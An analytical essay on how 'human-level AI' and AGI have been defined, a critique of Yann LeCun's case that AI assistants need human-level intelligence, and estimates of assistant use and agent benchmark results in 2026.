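# Human-level AI as a near-term goal, and what "human-level" is taken to mean

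## What "human-level" leaves unspecified

Human-level artificial intelligence (AI) is AI that matches people in intelligence or performance. Researchers have pursued it since the field began, and it is also a reference point in tests, surveys and forecasts of AI progress. A related term, artificial general intelligence (AGI), means AI with broad ability, and most definitions of it also compare the machine with humans. Several companies say they are building such systems. Some researchers, including the computer scientist Yann LeCun, think even everyday products such as AI assistants will need them.

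"Human-level" is not a fixed standard, because people differ greatly from one another, and any one person is good at a few things and poor at most. Stanford HAI's *What is AGI (Artificial General Intelligence)?*, a glossary entry from the university's AI institute, calls the term AGI controversial partly because people mean different things by "human-level intelligence" and because no test is generally accepted.

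### From Turing to "AGI"

John McCarthy, the American computer scientist who initiated the Dartmouth summer project on AI in 1955, used the phrase in the title of a late paper, *From here to human-level AI* (2007). McCarthy thought the first scientific discussion of the idea was a 1947 lecture by Alan Turing. According to McCarthy (2004), all the early workers in AI aimed for human level, and AI as an industrial technology with limited aims came along only in the 1970s.

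McCarthy complained that researchers had redefined AI so that humans kept parts of the task that a human-level program would have to do for itself, above all deciding what is relevant. He gave the example of a physics exam that asks how to find the height of a building with a barometer. The expected answer uses the difference in air pressure between the ground and the roof. A student might instead drop the barometer and time its fall, or offer it to the janitor in exchange for being told the height. Whoever grades these answers needs facts that nobody could have listed beforehand, but almost every AI program of the day used only facts that a person had listed for it.

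McCarthy was far less precise about the level itself. In *What is Artificial Intelligence?*, McCarthy (2007) wrote that the ultimate effort is to make programs that solve problems and achieve goals "as well as humans", but he did not specify which humans.

In a 2005 article, Nils Nilsson, also at Stanford, tried to define the level by proposing an "employment test" to replace the Turing test, which a machine passes by convincing a judge in conversation that it is human. Foresight Institute's *robo habilis* reprints the core of the proposal. To pass, AI programs must be able to do the jobs that humans ordinarily do, and the fraction of those jobs that machines can do acceptably measures progress. Nilsson took a sample of jobs from America's Job Bank, which his 2008 lecture slides, *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science*, describe as a list of more than 1,500 jobs. The sample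 includes computer programmers, paralegals, dishwashers, roofers' helpers and marriage counsellors. To colleagues who would call the test far too difficult, he asked what they thought human-level AI meant, since humans do all of those jobs.

Humans collectively pass Nilsson's employment test, but no individual does. *What is AGI?* (2013), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, suggests turning the test into a series of vocational exams, one per job, and doubts that any single person could pass the exams for a long list of jobs. It adds that many unusually skilled people might pass nearly all of them if they had a lifetime to train for each. It also notes that Nilsson softened the test as he went, from requiring machines to perform the jobs to requiring only that people have the capability to automate them.

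The employment test also doesn't require the generality that Nilsson wanted from his research programme, since a thousand special-purpose machines could pass it between them. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) quotes a passage from the same article in which Nilsson argued for general-purpose systems that could learn any of the thousands of jobs people do.

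Around 2002, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel was editing a book on powerful AI with Cassio Pennachin. Its provisional title was "Real AI", which he knew was too controversial. Goertzel recounts in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that he emailed friends for suggestions, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, proposed "artificial general intelligence" (AGI). Goertzel learned only afterwards that Mark Gubrud had used the words in a 1997 paper on military technology, *Nanotechnology and International Security*. Goertzel dates the book to 2005, while IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* says he popularised the term in 2007. An annual conference on AGI has met since 2008.

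Goertzel never thought "artificial general intelligence" was a good description, because no real intelligence is totally general and every system will handle some kinds of problem better than others. In practice, researchers used humans as the standard for generality, and by 2012 Adams and colleagues had combined the two terms in a paper's title as "human-level artificial general intelligence".

### The choices

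Anyone who calls a system human-level has to choose which humans to compare it with. The newsletter essay *agi (disambiguation)* includes the question "Better than some humans, or all of them?" The choice matters because the typical adult, the typical member of a profession and the best person in the world differ widely at most skills.

A definition of "human-level" must also specify which tasks count. Nilsson's list contains only paid work, so it includes dishwashing but not raising one's own children. Adams and colleagues adopt Nilsson's goal but then describe their aim as the full breadth of "cognitive and intellectual abilities", which seems to exclude dishwashing. By contrast, the "coffee test" that Goertzel and others proposed in 2012, which MIRI lists among the rival definitions, requires physical work. The machine must enter an ordinary American house and work out how to make coffee.

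"Human-level" also leaves open whether AI must match people at all tasks or only most of them. AI Impacts' *Human-Level AI* (2014), a reference page from a group that surveys AI researchers, says that requiring every economically useful skill sets the bar too high, since it would matter little if a few diners insisted on human waiters. But it is hard to know how far to lower the bar. For example, it is unclear whether machines would count as human-level at cutting hair if they gave slightly worse haircuts but did so cheaply enough to replace every hairdresser.

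A fourth choice is whether to measure what a system can do now or what it could learn to do. A school-leaver can do very few of Nilsson's 1,500 jobs immediately but could learn many of them. Goertzel's "robot college student" test, which requires a machine to enrol at a university and earn a degree as people do, rewards learning. A single exam taken by a newly built system mostly measures what it can already do.

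People most often forget to specify cost. AI Impacts distinguishes AI that can reproduce a human at any cost and speed from AI that can replace a human, which must be as cheap as a person and work in the same situations. A machine that did everything a person does for ten billion dollars a year would be human-level only in the first sense. That sense is relevant to how people will react to such a machine and whether it might seize resources illicitly, while the second is relevant to wages, employment and economic growth.

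How long human-level AI would take to become as cheap as a human worker depends on its starting price. Suppose, for illustration, that a worker costs $100,000 a year and that the cost of running a system halves annually. A system that starts at ten times the worker's cost would match it in a little over three years, while one that starts at $10 billion a year would take almost seventeen. AI Impacts notes that few applications cost more than ten times as much to run as a human, which suggests a short delay. It draws no firm conclusion, because some do cost more and an early system might also be much slower than a person.

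"Human-level" also leaves open whether a single system must have all the abilities or several may share them. MIRI imagines a "Kludge AI" that combines the best narrow programs of the day, but does not consider it generally intelligent because it could not necessarily apply what it learned in one field to another. The term also doesn't specify whether the AI must be in use or merely possible. AI Impacts asks its survey respondents to consider feasibility and ignore adoption, and Nilsson's softened test uses the same criterion.

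Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, gives several of these choices a mathematical form. A claim that a system A is an AGI, he argues, has no meaning until someone states four things: a family of tasks T, a distribution μ that says how often each task comes up, a performance measure Π, and a budget B of computing, time and other resources. One can then compute the system's average performance,

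G = E[Π(τ, A; B)], for tasks τ drawn from μ,

or, more strictly, find the score that it reaches on at least a share 1 − δ of the tasks. With δ at 0.05 the system may fall short on one task in twenty. An average forgives a disastrous weakness if strengths elsewhere make up for it, and the stricter measure does not, unless the weakness falls within the permitted share.

Majumdar then rejects "human-level" altogether as a definition, calling it a sociological comparison. That seems right as mathematics, but an economist who wants to know whether firms will replace their staff is asking for a sociological comparison. Chace reports in *Never work with children or animals … or humans* that Goertzel regards the human level as arbitrary but grants that it is an important yardstick for economists.

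### Ten tasks, seven readings

A hypothetical example shows how much depends on these choices. Suppose we compare one system with humans on ten tasks. For each task, we ask whether the system does it better than a typical adult, a typical professional and the best human alive, and whether using the system costs less than paying a person.

| Task | Beats typical adult | Beats typical professional | Beats best human | Cheaper than a paid person |
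|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding up large accounts | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Finding a passage in a huge archive | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Translating a contract | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Writing a routine program | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Proofreading a report | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Diagnosing from written case notes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Planning a conference | Yes | No | No | No |
| Writing a short story | Yes | No | No | No |
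| Counselling a couple | Yes | No | No | No |
| Cleaning an unfamiliar house | No | No | No | No |

The system beats the typical adult at nine tasks, the typical professional at six and the best human at two, and it is cheaper at five. If "most" means more than half, seven readings of "human-level" give these verdicts:

| Reading | Score | Human-level? |
|---|---|---|
| Typical adult, most tasks, any cost | 9 of 10 | Yes |
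| Typical adult, all tasks, any cost | 9 of 10 | No |
| Typical adult, all non-physical tasks, any cost | 9 of 9 | Yes |
| Typical professional, most tasks, any cost | 6 of 10 | Yes |
| Typical professional, most tasks, cheaper than a person | 5 of 10 | No |
| Typical professional, most non-physical tasks, cheaper than a person | 5 of 9 | Yes |
| Best human, most tasks, any cost | 2 of 10 | No |

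The system is the same on every line. Leaving house-cleaning out of the count makes "better and cheaper than professionals at most tasks" true instead of false. The result can also depend on whether the definition includes what the system could learn. If a month's practice would bring its cleaning up to the standard of a typical adult, then counting what it could learn means it meets that standard on all ten tasks.

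The weight given to each task also matters, as Majumdar's distribution μ implies. The tables count each task once. If cleaning made up 40 per cent of the hours people work and the other nine tasks shared the rest equally, the system would beat the typical professional in 40 per cent of the work instead of 60. The totals also don't show which tasks the system does both well and cheaply. Here the system beats professionals at all five cheap tasks, but the totals could be the same if it beat them at only one of the five.

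A forecast that names a year for human-level AI needs a definition that settles cases like the invented system, on which the readings split four to three. The best case for calling this pedantry comes from McCarthy, who argued that some concepts are inherently approximate and that defining them precisely is a waste of time. Nobody can say exactly which rocks belong to Mount Everest, yet Hillary and Tenzing plainly climbed it. Similarly, a pocket calculator is not human-level on any reading, and a machine that outdid every human at everything for a penny an hour would be at least human-level on all of them. McCarthy's argument holds for cases like these, where the readings agree, but not for the invented system.

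### Why matching people at everything means exceeding them at much

The invented system is far above people at some tasks and below them at others, an unevenness many writers now call "jaggedness". Computers have long been like this. McCarthy wrote that programs in 2007 might have some abilities that children develop only as teenagers and lack others that two-year-olds have. He thought this was because programmers could build in only the mental mechanisms they understood. Today's systems learn most of what they do from data, so that explanation no longer applies, but their abilities are still uneven. *agi (disambiguation)* says that AI discovered new proteins before it could count the letter r in "strawberry".

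On the strict reading, a human-level system must be at least as good as a person at every task, so it qualifies only once it matches the person at its weakest task relative to them. Unless it reaches human level at every task at the same time, it will already be better than the person at other tasks, perhaps much better at some. By the time the invented system can clean a house as well as a typical adult, it will outdo professionals at six other tasks and the best human alive at two. AI Impacts therefore expects the first system that is human-level in this sense to look "very super-human", and warns that predictions about human-level AI may start to come true before any system technically qualifies. For example, translators and proofreaders could lose their work years before a system can do every household chore as well as a person.

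The conclusion depends on machine abilities staying uneven until the end. It would not apply to a machine whose strengths and weaknesses closely matched a person's, but the history of AI gives little reason to expect one. MIRI recalls that in 1976 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that a chess program of grandmaster strength would bring us "within an ace" of machine ultra-intelligence. Machines later beat the best human players, but Adams and colleagues note that Deep Blue, the IBM program that defeated Garry Kasparov, could not readily apply its skill to anything else without substantial reprogramming.

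The strict standard is clear, but AI would meet it late. A looser standard requires only that a system be competitive with a human, better at some tasks and worse at others. AI Impacts mentions this standard but sets it aside as hard to define meaningfully, because companies already pay more for some machines than for a worker, and in that sense a microscope might be superhuman.

Unevenness also makes tests designed for people a poor measure of machines. The OECD's *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 1* explains that the designers of such tests assume that everyone taking them shares the basic features of human intelligence. For example, psychologists can learn from a child's ability to repeat a long string of digits because it correlates with other mental abilities, but McCarthy remarked that the task is trivial for a computer.

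### Three questions in "near-term goal"

Calling human-level AI a near-term goal conflates three claims, each of which can be true without the others: that developers are aiming for it, that they can reach it soon, and that they should aim for it.

In 2008 Nilsson told students that researchers were applying AI tools in biology, medicine and business, but that little work was going into human-level AI. Now the leading laboratories have all named AGI as their goal, at least informally, but there is little consensus among them on what it is, according to *agi (disambiguation)*. OpenAI, for example, defines it by economically valuable work. Two firms can therefore both say they are pursuing AGI while working towards different machines.

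McCarthy declined to forecast when human-level AI would be reached, because most researchers thought it needed fundamental new ideas and nobody can predict when those will come. A forecaster who gives a date also has to say which reading of "human-level" it assumes. The invented system already counts as human-level on four of the seven readings above, and on the other three it might be one year or thirty years away from doing so.

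Whether AI should aim for human level is a question of value, which neither ambition nor feasibility settles. Nilsson called for a focused effort to build such machines. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson quotes Nilsson's article with misgivings and warns of a "Turing Trap", in which power becomes so concentrated that those without it have no way to improve their lot (Brynjolfsson, 2022). The choice of definition also affects what engineers should work on next. A team that wants the hypothetical machine to match a typical adult at everything should teach it to clean houses, while a team that wants it to be better and cheaper than professionals at most tasks would progress fastest by making its diagnoses cheaper.

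## Yann LeCun's argument that AI assistants need human-level intelligence

Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for their work on deep learning. Until late 2025 he was chief AI scientist at Meta, which makes both an AI assistant and smart glasses to carry it. He has argued that assistants like these give engineers a practical reason to build human-level AI. In March 2024 he put the case in a lecture at Harvard, and the slides, *Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2024), contain an argument that runs roughly as follows:

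1. In the near future, AI assistants will mediate all our interactions with the digital world.
2. To do that, an assistant must understand how the world works, remember, reason and plan.
3. Only a machine with human-level intelligence can do those things.
4. So we need machines with human-level intelligence.
5. We are nowhere near having them.

LeCun doesn't state the third step, but he needs it to get from the second to the fourth. He illustrates the assistant with the film *Her* (2013), in which a man falls in love with his operating system, and with smart glasses that talk to the wearer and display things. At one point he raises the requirement to "(super-)human-level" and compares having such an assistant to having a staff of smart people.

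LeCun concludes that researchers who want human-level AI should work on something other than large language models (LLMs). Today's assistants run on LLMs, which he thinks can never reach human level.

### Dinner tables and house cats

LeCun uses everyday tasks to show how far AI is from human level. Any ten-year-old can learn to clear the dinner table and fill the dishwasher in one go, but no robot can. Any 17-year-old can learn to drive in 20 hours of practice, but no car can yet drive itself everywhere a person could.

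These examples specify several things that "human-level" usually leaves open. The comparison is with ordinary children and teenagers, physical tasks count, and a system has to learn quickly as well as perform well. The hypothetical system that beat a typical adult at nine tasks out of ten would not meet this standard, because its one weakness was cleaning an unfamiliar house.

LeCun has since come to define intelligence almost entirely by learning. In 2024 he described it as a collection of skills plus the ability to learn new ones quickly. By April 2026, in his slides for a lecture at Brown University, *World Models* (LeCun, 2026), he defined it as the ability to accomplish new tasks with little or no training. This definition lets him grant that AI can write code and pass the bar exam while denying that it is close to human intelligence.

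The 20 hours of driving practice are only a small part of the teenager's training. By the first lesson, a 17-year-old has spent nearly 100,000 waking hours watching things move, fall and collide. LeCun would agree, since he thinks machines lack this experience. The fair comparison is therefore between those 20 hours and the time a machine takes to learn a new task after its general training, and how much general training it needs is a separate question.

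LeCun's third example is that any house cat can plan complex actions. He includes animals partly because they have no language, so whatever a cat knows about jumping onto a shelf it learned without words. He also expects machines to reach the level of a cat or a dog before that of a person. In a published conversation with James Manyika of Google, *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he uses "advanced machine intelligence" for the kind of intelligence found in animals and humans, and "human-level AI" for systems with all the capabilities of humans, perhaps better ones in some domains.

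LeCun's progression from cat-level to human-level intelligence is hard to reconcile with what he said in a March 2024 interview, published as the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*. He denied that intelligence can be measured on a single scale and said that orangutans are smarter than humans in some ways. If so, a machine could be much better than any cat at booking flights and much worse at jumping onto shelves, and there would be no fact about which level it had reached.

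### Does an assistant need all of this?

The third step of the argument is the weakest. LeCun wants assistants to answer our questions, help us in daily life and understand our preferences, but a person who had never learned to drive could do all of this well.

LeCun has given counterexamples to this argument himself. He told Fridman about a language model that could take orders for a pizza shop over WhatsApp, asking customers about size and toppings, and about Metamate, an assistant that answers Meta employees' questions about the company. He called Metamate "very useful". Both mediate people's dealings with the digital world, and neither comes close to meeting his standard for human-level intelligence.

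Users mostly need an assistant to be reliable at the tasks they give it. An assistant that runs 50 small errands a day and gets 98 per cent of them right makes one mistake a day. That is fine if it plays the wrong song but terrible if it pays the wrong person, unless it asks before doing anything irreversible. Human-level intelligence wouldn't fix this, since intelligent people make slips too. An assistant should also be far better than people at remembering things like phone numbers, and it can be far worse at physical tasks like loading a dishwasher.

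The best defence of LeCun's inference depends on the word "all". Developers can train an assistant for a fixed list of tasks, but one that mediates everything will get requests nobody foresaw. LeCun told Fridman that fine-tuning might cover 80 per cent of what people ask, and that the remainder is a "long tail" too big to cover this way. The system has to reason to handle that remainder. This is a good argument for an assistant that can cope with unfamiliar requests, or at least notice when it can't.

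But those requests are mostly digital. In the same interview, LeCun suggested that a system might plan in a world made up of the internet, with actions such as searching, querying a database or calling a calculator. An assistant with a good model of that world could plan a great deal without knowing how physical objects behave. Smart glasses weaken this reply somewhat, because an assistant that watches its owner cook will need some of that physical knowledge.

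LeCun also made a more modest prediction in an undated interview with NYU's Center for Data Science, where he expected "a lot of interaction" to come through "digital companions". If assistants handle a lot of our digital lives but not all of them, people can deal with the rare cases themselves, and the argument for human-level machines mostly disappears.

The argument also has a timing problem. The Harvard slides put human-level AI "years to decades" away, and LeCun told Fridman the same month that it would take "at least a decade and probably much more". If human-level AI is more than ten years away and assistants need it to mediate everything, they won't mediate everything within ten years. LeCun could resolve this by extending "near future" to 15 or 20 years, or by saying that assistants will spread first and become human-level later.

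The second fits better with what has happened. A slide in LeCun's September 2025 talk, *SSL, JEPA, World Models and the Future of AI* (LeCun, 2025), is headed "The Ubiquitous AI Assistant is Becoming A Reality" and shows Meta's Ray-Ban glasses, already on sale, with a voice link to the Meta AI assistant. His Harvard slides had listed Meta AI among the LLMs, the technology he calls "doomed". So assistants run on LLMs for now, and human-level AI is needed, if at all, for what people still won't delegate to them.

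### Counting a child's bytes

LeCun supports his last premise, that we are nowhere near human-level AI, with two calculations about LLMs. One compares the text that an LLM trains on with what a four-year-old has seen. An LLM reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so its data is the number of tokens times the bytes in each. For the child, LeCun multiplies waking time by the rate at which the optic nerves carry information to the brain. The result changed greatly between the Harvard and Brown lectures:

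| | March 2024 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens of training text | 1 × 10¹³ | 3 × 10¹³ |
| Bytes per token | 2 | 3 |
| **LLM's total, in bytes** | 2 × 10¹³ | 0.9 × 10¹⁴ |
| Child's waking hours by age four | 16,000 | 16,000 |
| Optic nerve fibres | 2 million | 2 million |
| Bytes per fibre per second | 10 | 1 |
| **Child's total, in bytes** | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 1.1 × 10¹⁴ |
| Child's total divided by LLM's | About 55 | About 1.2 |

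In 2024 LeCun rounded the ratio to 50. The new inputs were already in the September 2025 slides.

LeCun now assumes the LLM is trained on three times as much text and counts three bytes per token instead of two, which makes its total 4.5 times larger. That alone would have left the child with about 12 times as much data as the LLM. The rest of the lead disappeared because he also cut his estimate of how much data each optic nerve fibre carries by a factor of ten. This cut doesn't reflect progress in AI, and the slides give no reason for it.

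In 2024 LeCun added that a child overtakes an LLM within 300 hours. On the new figures it takes 12,500 hours, or more than three of the child's first four years. He still concludes that the child "has seen more data than an LLM", but the LLM would have seen more if developers had trained it on 4 × 10¹³ tokens instead of 3 × 10¹³. At other times he has claimed only that the two amounts are equal. Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* quotes him saying that a four-year-old has taken in "as much information through vision as the biggest LLMs".

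Counting bytes is a rough way to compare a child's visual input with an LLM's training text. By LeCun's method, a child staring at a blank wall takes in as much per second as one watching a juggler. Text is far less repetitive than visual input, and Fridman objected that language is already highly compressed. In January 2024, an interviewer for TIME made the related point that text encodes the history of human knowledge, while a small child's eyes mostly deliver basic facts about space and objects. If either is right, an LLM has more to learn from than a child who has taken in the same number of bytes.

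LeCun told TIME that most human knowledge never gets into text, because people acquire it in their first year, before they can talk. He also told Fridman that people don't need to tell each other what they all already know. Fridman thought that enough jokes about dropped cups would reveal gravity, but LeCun thought most of what babies learn about the physical world isn't in text in any form.

I think this reply is the part of the argument worth keeping, and it doesn't depend on the byte counts at all.

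The argument would be just as strong if the ratio were one to fifty. The new, nearly equal totals even support it better than the old ones did, because a child learns to handle cups and chairs from about as much data as an LLM uses to learn law and programming. The source of the data therefore seems to matter more than the volume.

Children born blind grow up to reason and plan, so vision can't be essential to either. LeCun tells Fridman that touch has a similar bandwidth to sight, so he could answer that these children still get plenty of sensory data. Either way, his point about sensory data matters much more for a robot that clears tables than for an assistant that makes restaurant reservations.

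### Errors that multiply

The other calculation is about the way LLMs write. An LLM produces one token, adds it to the text so far, and uses the result to choose the next. Suppose each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, and that the answer can never get back in. Then the probability that an answer of n tokens is correct is

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

At an error rate of one token in a thousand (e = 0.001), an answer of 100 tokens is correct about 90 per cent of the time, and one of 1,000 tokens about 37 per cent. An answer of 10,000 tokens has roughly a 1 in 22,000 chance of being correct. LeCun concluded in the Harvard slides that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

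The formula follows from its two assumptions, but both are doubtful. The first is that errors are independent, which LeCun himself described to Fridman as "a very strong assumption". His 2025 slides state this assumption next to the formula. In practice a model is much more likely to err on some questions than on others. Suppose it never errs on half of all questions and errs on one token in 500 on the other half. The average error rate is still one in a thousand, but 57 per cent of 1,000-token answers are correct, as are 50 per cent of 10,000-token answers.

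The second assumption is that errors are permanent, but a model can reread its work, notice a contradiction and redo a step, or run a program it has written and see that it crashes. If it catches and repairs 99 per cent of its errors, the rate of uncorrected errors falls from one token in a thousand to one in 100,000, and a 10,000-token answer is correct about 90 per cent of the time. The same formula would imply that hardly anyone could write a book if people couldn't correct their first drafts.

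The words "without a major redesign" give LeCun a partial answer. He tells Manyika that in some systems an LLM generates many candidate answers and a second network picks the best. In his view these are no longer pure LLMs, and what they do is a very primitive form of search. That distinction is reasonable, but it narrows his claim. If checking and choosing answers counts as a redesign, the formula applies only to LLMs that do neither, and companies need not sell those.

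LeCun's lists of what AI can do have also changed in ways that count against the formula. In 2024 he listed reasoning, planning, mathematics and tool use among the things LLMs are not good for. In September 2025 he mentioned AI systems that prove theorems, and in April 2026 he granted that AI can write code and win the International Mathematical Olympiad, where one false step can ruin a long proof. French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled* reports that at the VivaTech conference he called LLMs useful, and even superhuman at translation and some coding.

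To get a 10,000-token proof or program right half the time, a system can make only about one uncorrected error per 14,000 tokens. So either uncorrected errors have become very rare on long tasks of this kind, or the formula's assumptions are wrong. Either possibility undercuts the claim that length alone makes these systems fail.

Mathematics and programming are favourable cases, however. LeCun points out to Manyika that a system can run a program or check a proof, whereas a person has to judge the quality of most other outputs. An assistant can check some of its work, such as whether a hotel booking went through, but it can't as easily check whether the hotel will suit its user's mother. Errors could still accumulate over a long task if there are few points at which anyone can check the result. The formula does not appear in the text of the April 2026 slides.

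### World models and AMI Labs

LeCun's proposed redesign centres on a world model, which predicts how a situation will change if the system takes a given action. The system turns its sensory input into an abstract description of the current state. It then proposes a sequence of actions, and the world model predicts the outcome. A cost function scores that outcome by its distance from the goal, and extra terms that LeCun calls guardrails penalise unsafe outcomes. The system searches for the sequence with the lowest total cost before acting. Control engineers have long used this method, called model predictive control, but LeCun wants the machine to learn the model from data.

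Video is the obvious thing to learn from, but predicting it pixel by pixel works badly. When a camera pans across a room, LeCun explained to Fridman, a system may be able to predict that there will be a wall, but not the texture of the carpet. His solution is the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). An encoder converts the present observation x and the later observation y into abstract representations, s_x and s_y. A predictor then tries to work out s_y from s_x and the action a, so training reduces the difference between

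Pred(s_x, a) and s_y.

The encoder doesn't have to represent details that nobody could predict, so it can leave out the carpet. But it could also give every observation the same representation, which would make prediction perfect but useless. Training therefore has to reward representations that keep as much information as possible.

An assistant built like this would search for a good answer among abstract representations and then put it into words. In his Harvard slides, LeCun assigns the second step to an LLM, so his proposed replacement for today's assistants would still include one.

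The hard part is planning at several levels. LeCun's standard example is a trip from his office at New York University to Paris. The traveller has to get to the airport, which means finding a taxi, which means going down to the street. In 2024 he told Fridman that there had been "zero demonstration" of a system that had learned all the levels needed for such a plan. The 2026 slides show robots planning with learned world models but still present the full architecture as a long-term vision.

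LeCun left Meta in late 2025, after about 12 years, and is now executive chairman of Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reports that the company has $1.03 billion in funding. At the RAISE summit in July 2026, LeCun said he had left Meta to build world models and called LLMs a dead end (Dina, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, 2026).

### What happened to the assistants

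In January 2024, LeCun told TIME that "in the future" AI systems would mediate everyone's interaction with the digital world and replace search engines. Two months later, in the Harvard slides, he changed this to the "near future", and he used the same wording in September 2025. The April 2026 slides don't include a slide on assistants.

One lecture is weak evidence that he has changed his mind, but his circumstances had changed. Meta sells assistants to the public, while the applications he listed for AMI Labs are in industries such as healthcare, manufacturing and aerospace. One of his examples is an Airbus A380 with 25,000 sensors that each take 5,000 measurements a second. No person could follow the resulting 125 million measurements a second. A world model of the aircraft might be very valuable, but it would be strange to specify it as "human-level".

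In the earlier lectures, LeCun also used assistants to argue for open-source AI. He said that if everyone's information comes through assistants, a few companies on the American West Coast or in China shouldn't control them. That argument depends on assistants being widely used, and it works equally well if they are not very intelligent.

The 2026 slides leave out the assistants but still treat human-level AI as an aim. LeCun titles the comparison with the child "Why Human-Level AI Requires Real-World Data", and he still advises anyone interested in human-level AI not to work on LLMs. Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026) reports that he repeated the criticism at Sciences Po in Paris on 16 September 2026, saying that LLMs are not a viable path to human-like intelligence.

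LeCun's timeline has become vaguer. In the 2026 conversation with Manyika, he has no doubt that machines will match humans in all domains "at some point in the future", but he gives no year and thinks a few conceptual breakthroughs must come first. He dismisses the idea that a small team working in secret could get there within a few years. On this view, work on human-level AI should start now, but the assistants of the near future will not have human-level intelligence.

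## How much digital activity AI assistants handle in 2026

LeCun's prediction that AI assistants will mediate all our interactions with the digital world is easier to check than most claims about human-level AI. A reasonable measure is the share of people's searches, purchases, messages and software tasks that pass through an assistant:

M = actions that pass through an assistant ÷ all digital actions

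If LeCun is right, M will approach 100 per cent in the "near future". He gives no year, but ten years from his March 2024 lecture seems a generous deadline. For now, any estimate of M must rely on figures that companies and pollsters collected for other reasons.

### Users, searches, purchases and glasses

OpenAI counted 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, estimated that 6 billion people were online in 2025, so about one in five of them use OpenAI's assistant in a given week. The share who use any assistant is higher, because some people use only a rival such as Google's Gemini.

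One in five is far too high an estimate of M, however, because someone who asks one question a week counts as a weekly user, just like someone who works with the assistant all day. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji et al., 2025) reports that 700 million users were sending 18 billion messages a week in July 2025, or about 26 each. Suppose, for illustration, that a person performs 500 digital actions a week and that each message to the assistant replaces one of them. The assistant mediates about 5 per cent of that person's digital actions. If one in five people online use it this much and the rest not at all, M is about 1 per cent.

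The 500 is a guess. A measure based on time might also give a higher result, since a single request can replace an hour of programming. But on these assumptions, people would have to send nearly 50 times as many messages for M to reach half.

The figure is higher for search, because Google shows AI answers to people who never asked for an assistant. The Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025 and found that 18 per cent of their Google searches produced an AI summary. The share has probably risen since. People clicked on an ordinary result in 8 per cent of visits with a summary and 15 per cent of visits without one. Many evidently settled for the summary, although part of the difference may arise because Google shows summaries mostly for simple questions, which require fewer clicks.

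Purchases by agents (assistants that act on a user's behalf) are much harder to count, because a shop can only count those made by agents it recognises. Amazon complains that some agents don't identify themselves.

LeCun expects people to use AI assistants through smart glasses, but these are still rare. EssilorLuxottica, which makes Meta's Ray-Ban glasses, said it sold more than 7 million pairs of AI glasses in 2025, or about one pair for every 850 internet users. In his September 2025 slides, LeCun labelled a pair without a display "today" and a pair with a colour display and a control bracelet "future".

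### What agents can finish

Most use of assistants is still question and answer. To use software on a person's behalf, an assistant has to look at the screen, click and type. At the launch of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI's Mia Glaese said this ability was now "bringing real value to people every day" (Fortune, 2026).

The most demanding public test of this is XLANG Lab's *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of 108 long computer tasks. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, compared with two minutes in the first OSWorld. In one task, the agent must file an expenses claim on an old-fashioned web portal. To do this, it reads the company's guide, matches receipts in an email account to charges in a bank account, and finds the employee's details in an earlier report. A new email may arrive halfway through and change what the claim should include. If the evidence is inconsistent,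 the agent should ask the user, who is played by another AI model with limited knowledge of the task.

The benchmark scores the final state of the computer against a list of checkpoints, 27 per task on average. It reports the share of tasks an agent completed in full and a partial score that credits progress. The table shows some of the June 2026 results. The last column divides the cost of an attempt by the completion rate.

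| Model | Completed in full | Partial score | Cost per attempt | Cost per completed task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | $72.40 | About $350 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% | $33.60 | About $185 |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | $25.50 | About $195 |
| MiniMax M3 | 4.6% | 22.3% | $2.40 | About $50 |

A person paid $50 an hour would cost $80 for the median task. Only MiniMax M3 costs less, but its user would have to check about 22 attempts to find the one that worked.

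Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.5 per cent on the older, short tasks. *cua-speedrun* (2026), a paper on the speed of these agents, notes that several developers now report above-human scores on that test. So agents are already at human level on two-minute computer tasks, but they do worse on longer ones. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20 to 24 per cent of tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes, and none that take more than 163 minutes.

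According to *OSWorld 2.0*, the agents can click and code well enough, but they fail because they forget constraints, miss information that arrives during the task, guess when they should ask, and don't check their work. They spent less than 7 per cent of their effort finding and fixing their own mistakes.

### Why 72.6 per cent is not three and a half times better

*GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September announcement of the model, reports a partial score of 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0. Because this is not the share of tasks completed, it can't be compared directly with the June result, when agents completed a fifth of the tasks.

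*RSIAgent* (2026), a paper on agents that improve themselves, defines the two measures. If sᵢ is the agent's score on task i, from 0 to 1, and there are N tasks, then

Partial = 100 × (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_N) / N

Binary = 100 × (number of tasks with sᵢ = 1) / N

An agent that passed 26 of 27 equally weighted checkpoints on every task would have a partial score of 96 per cent and a binary score of zero, and users would still have to fix something in every task.

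The fair comparison is therefore with the partial score of 54.8 per cent in June, which makes the gain about 18 percentage points instead of 52. Even this comparison is rough, because OpenAI used the August version of the benchmark and only the 82 tasks that work without internet access. On the same basis, it lists Claude Opus 5 at 70.2 per cent and its own previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at 65.7 per cent.

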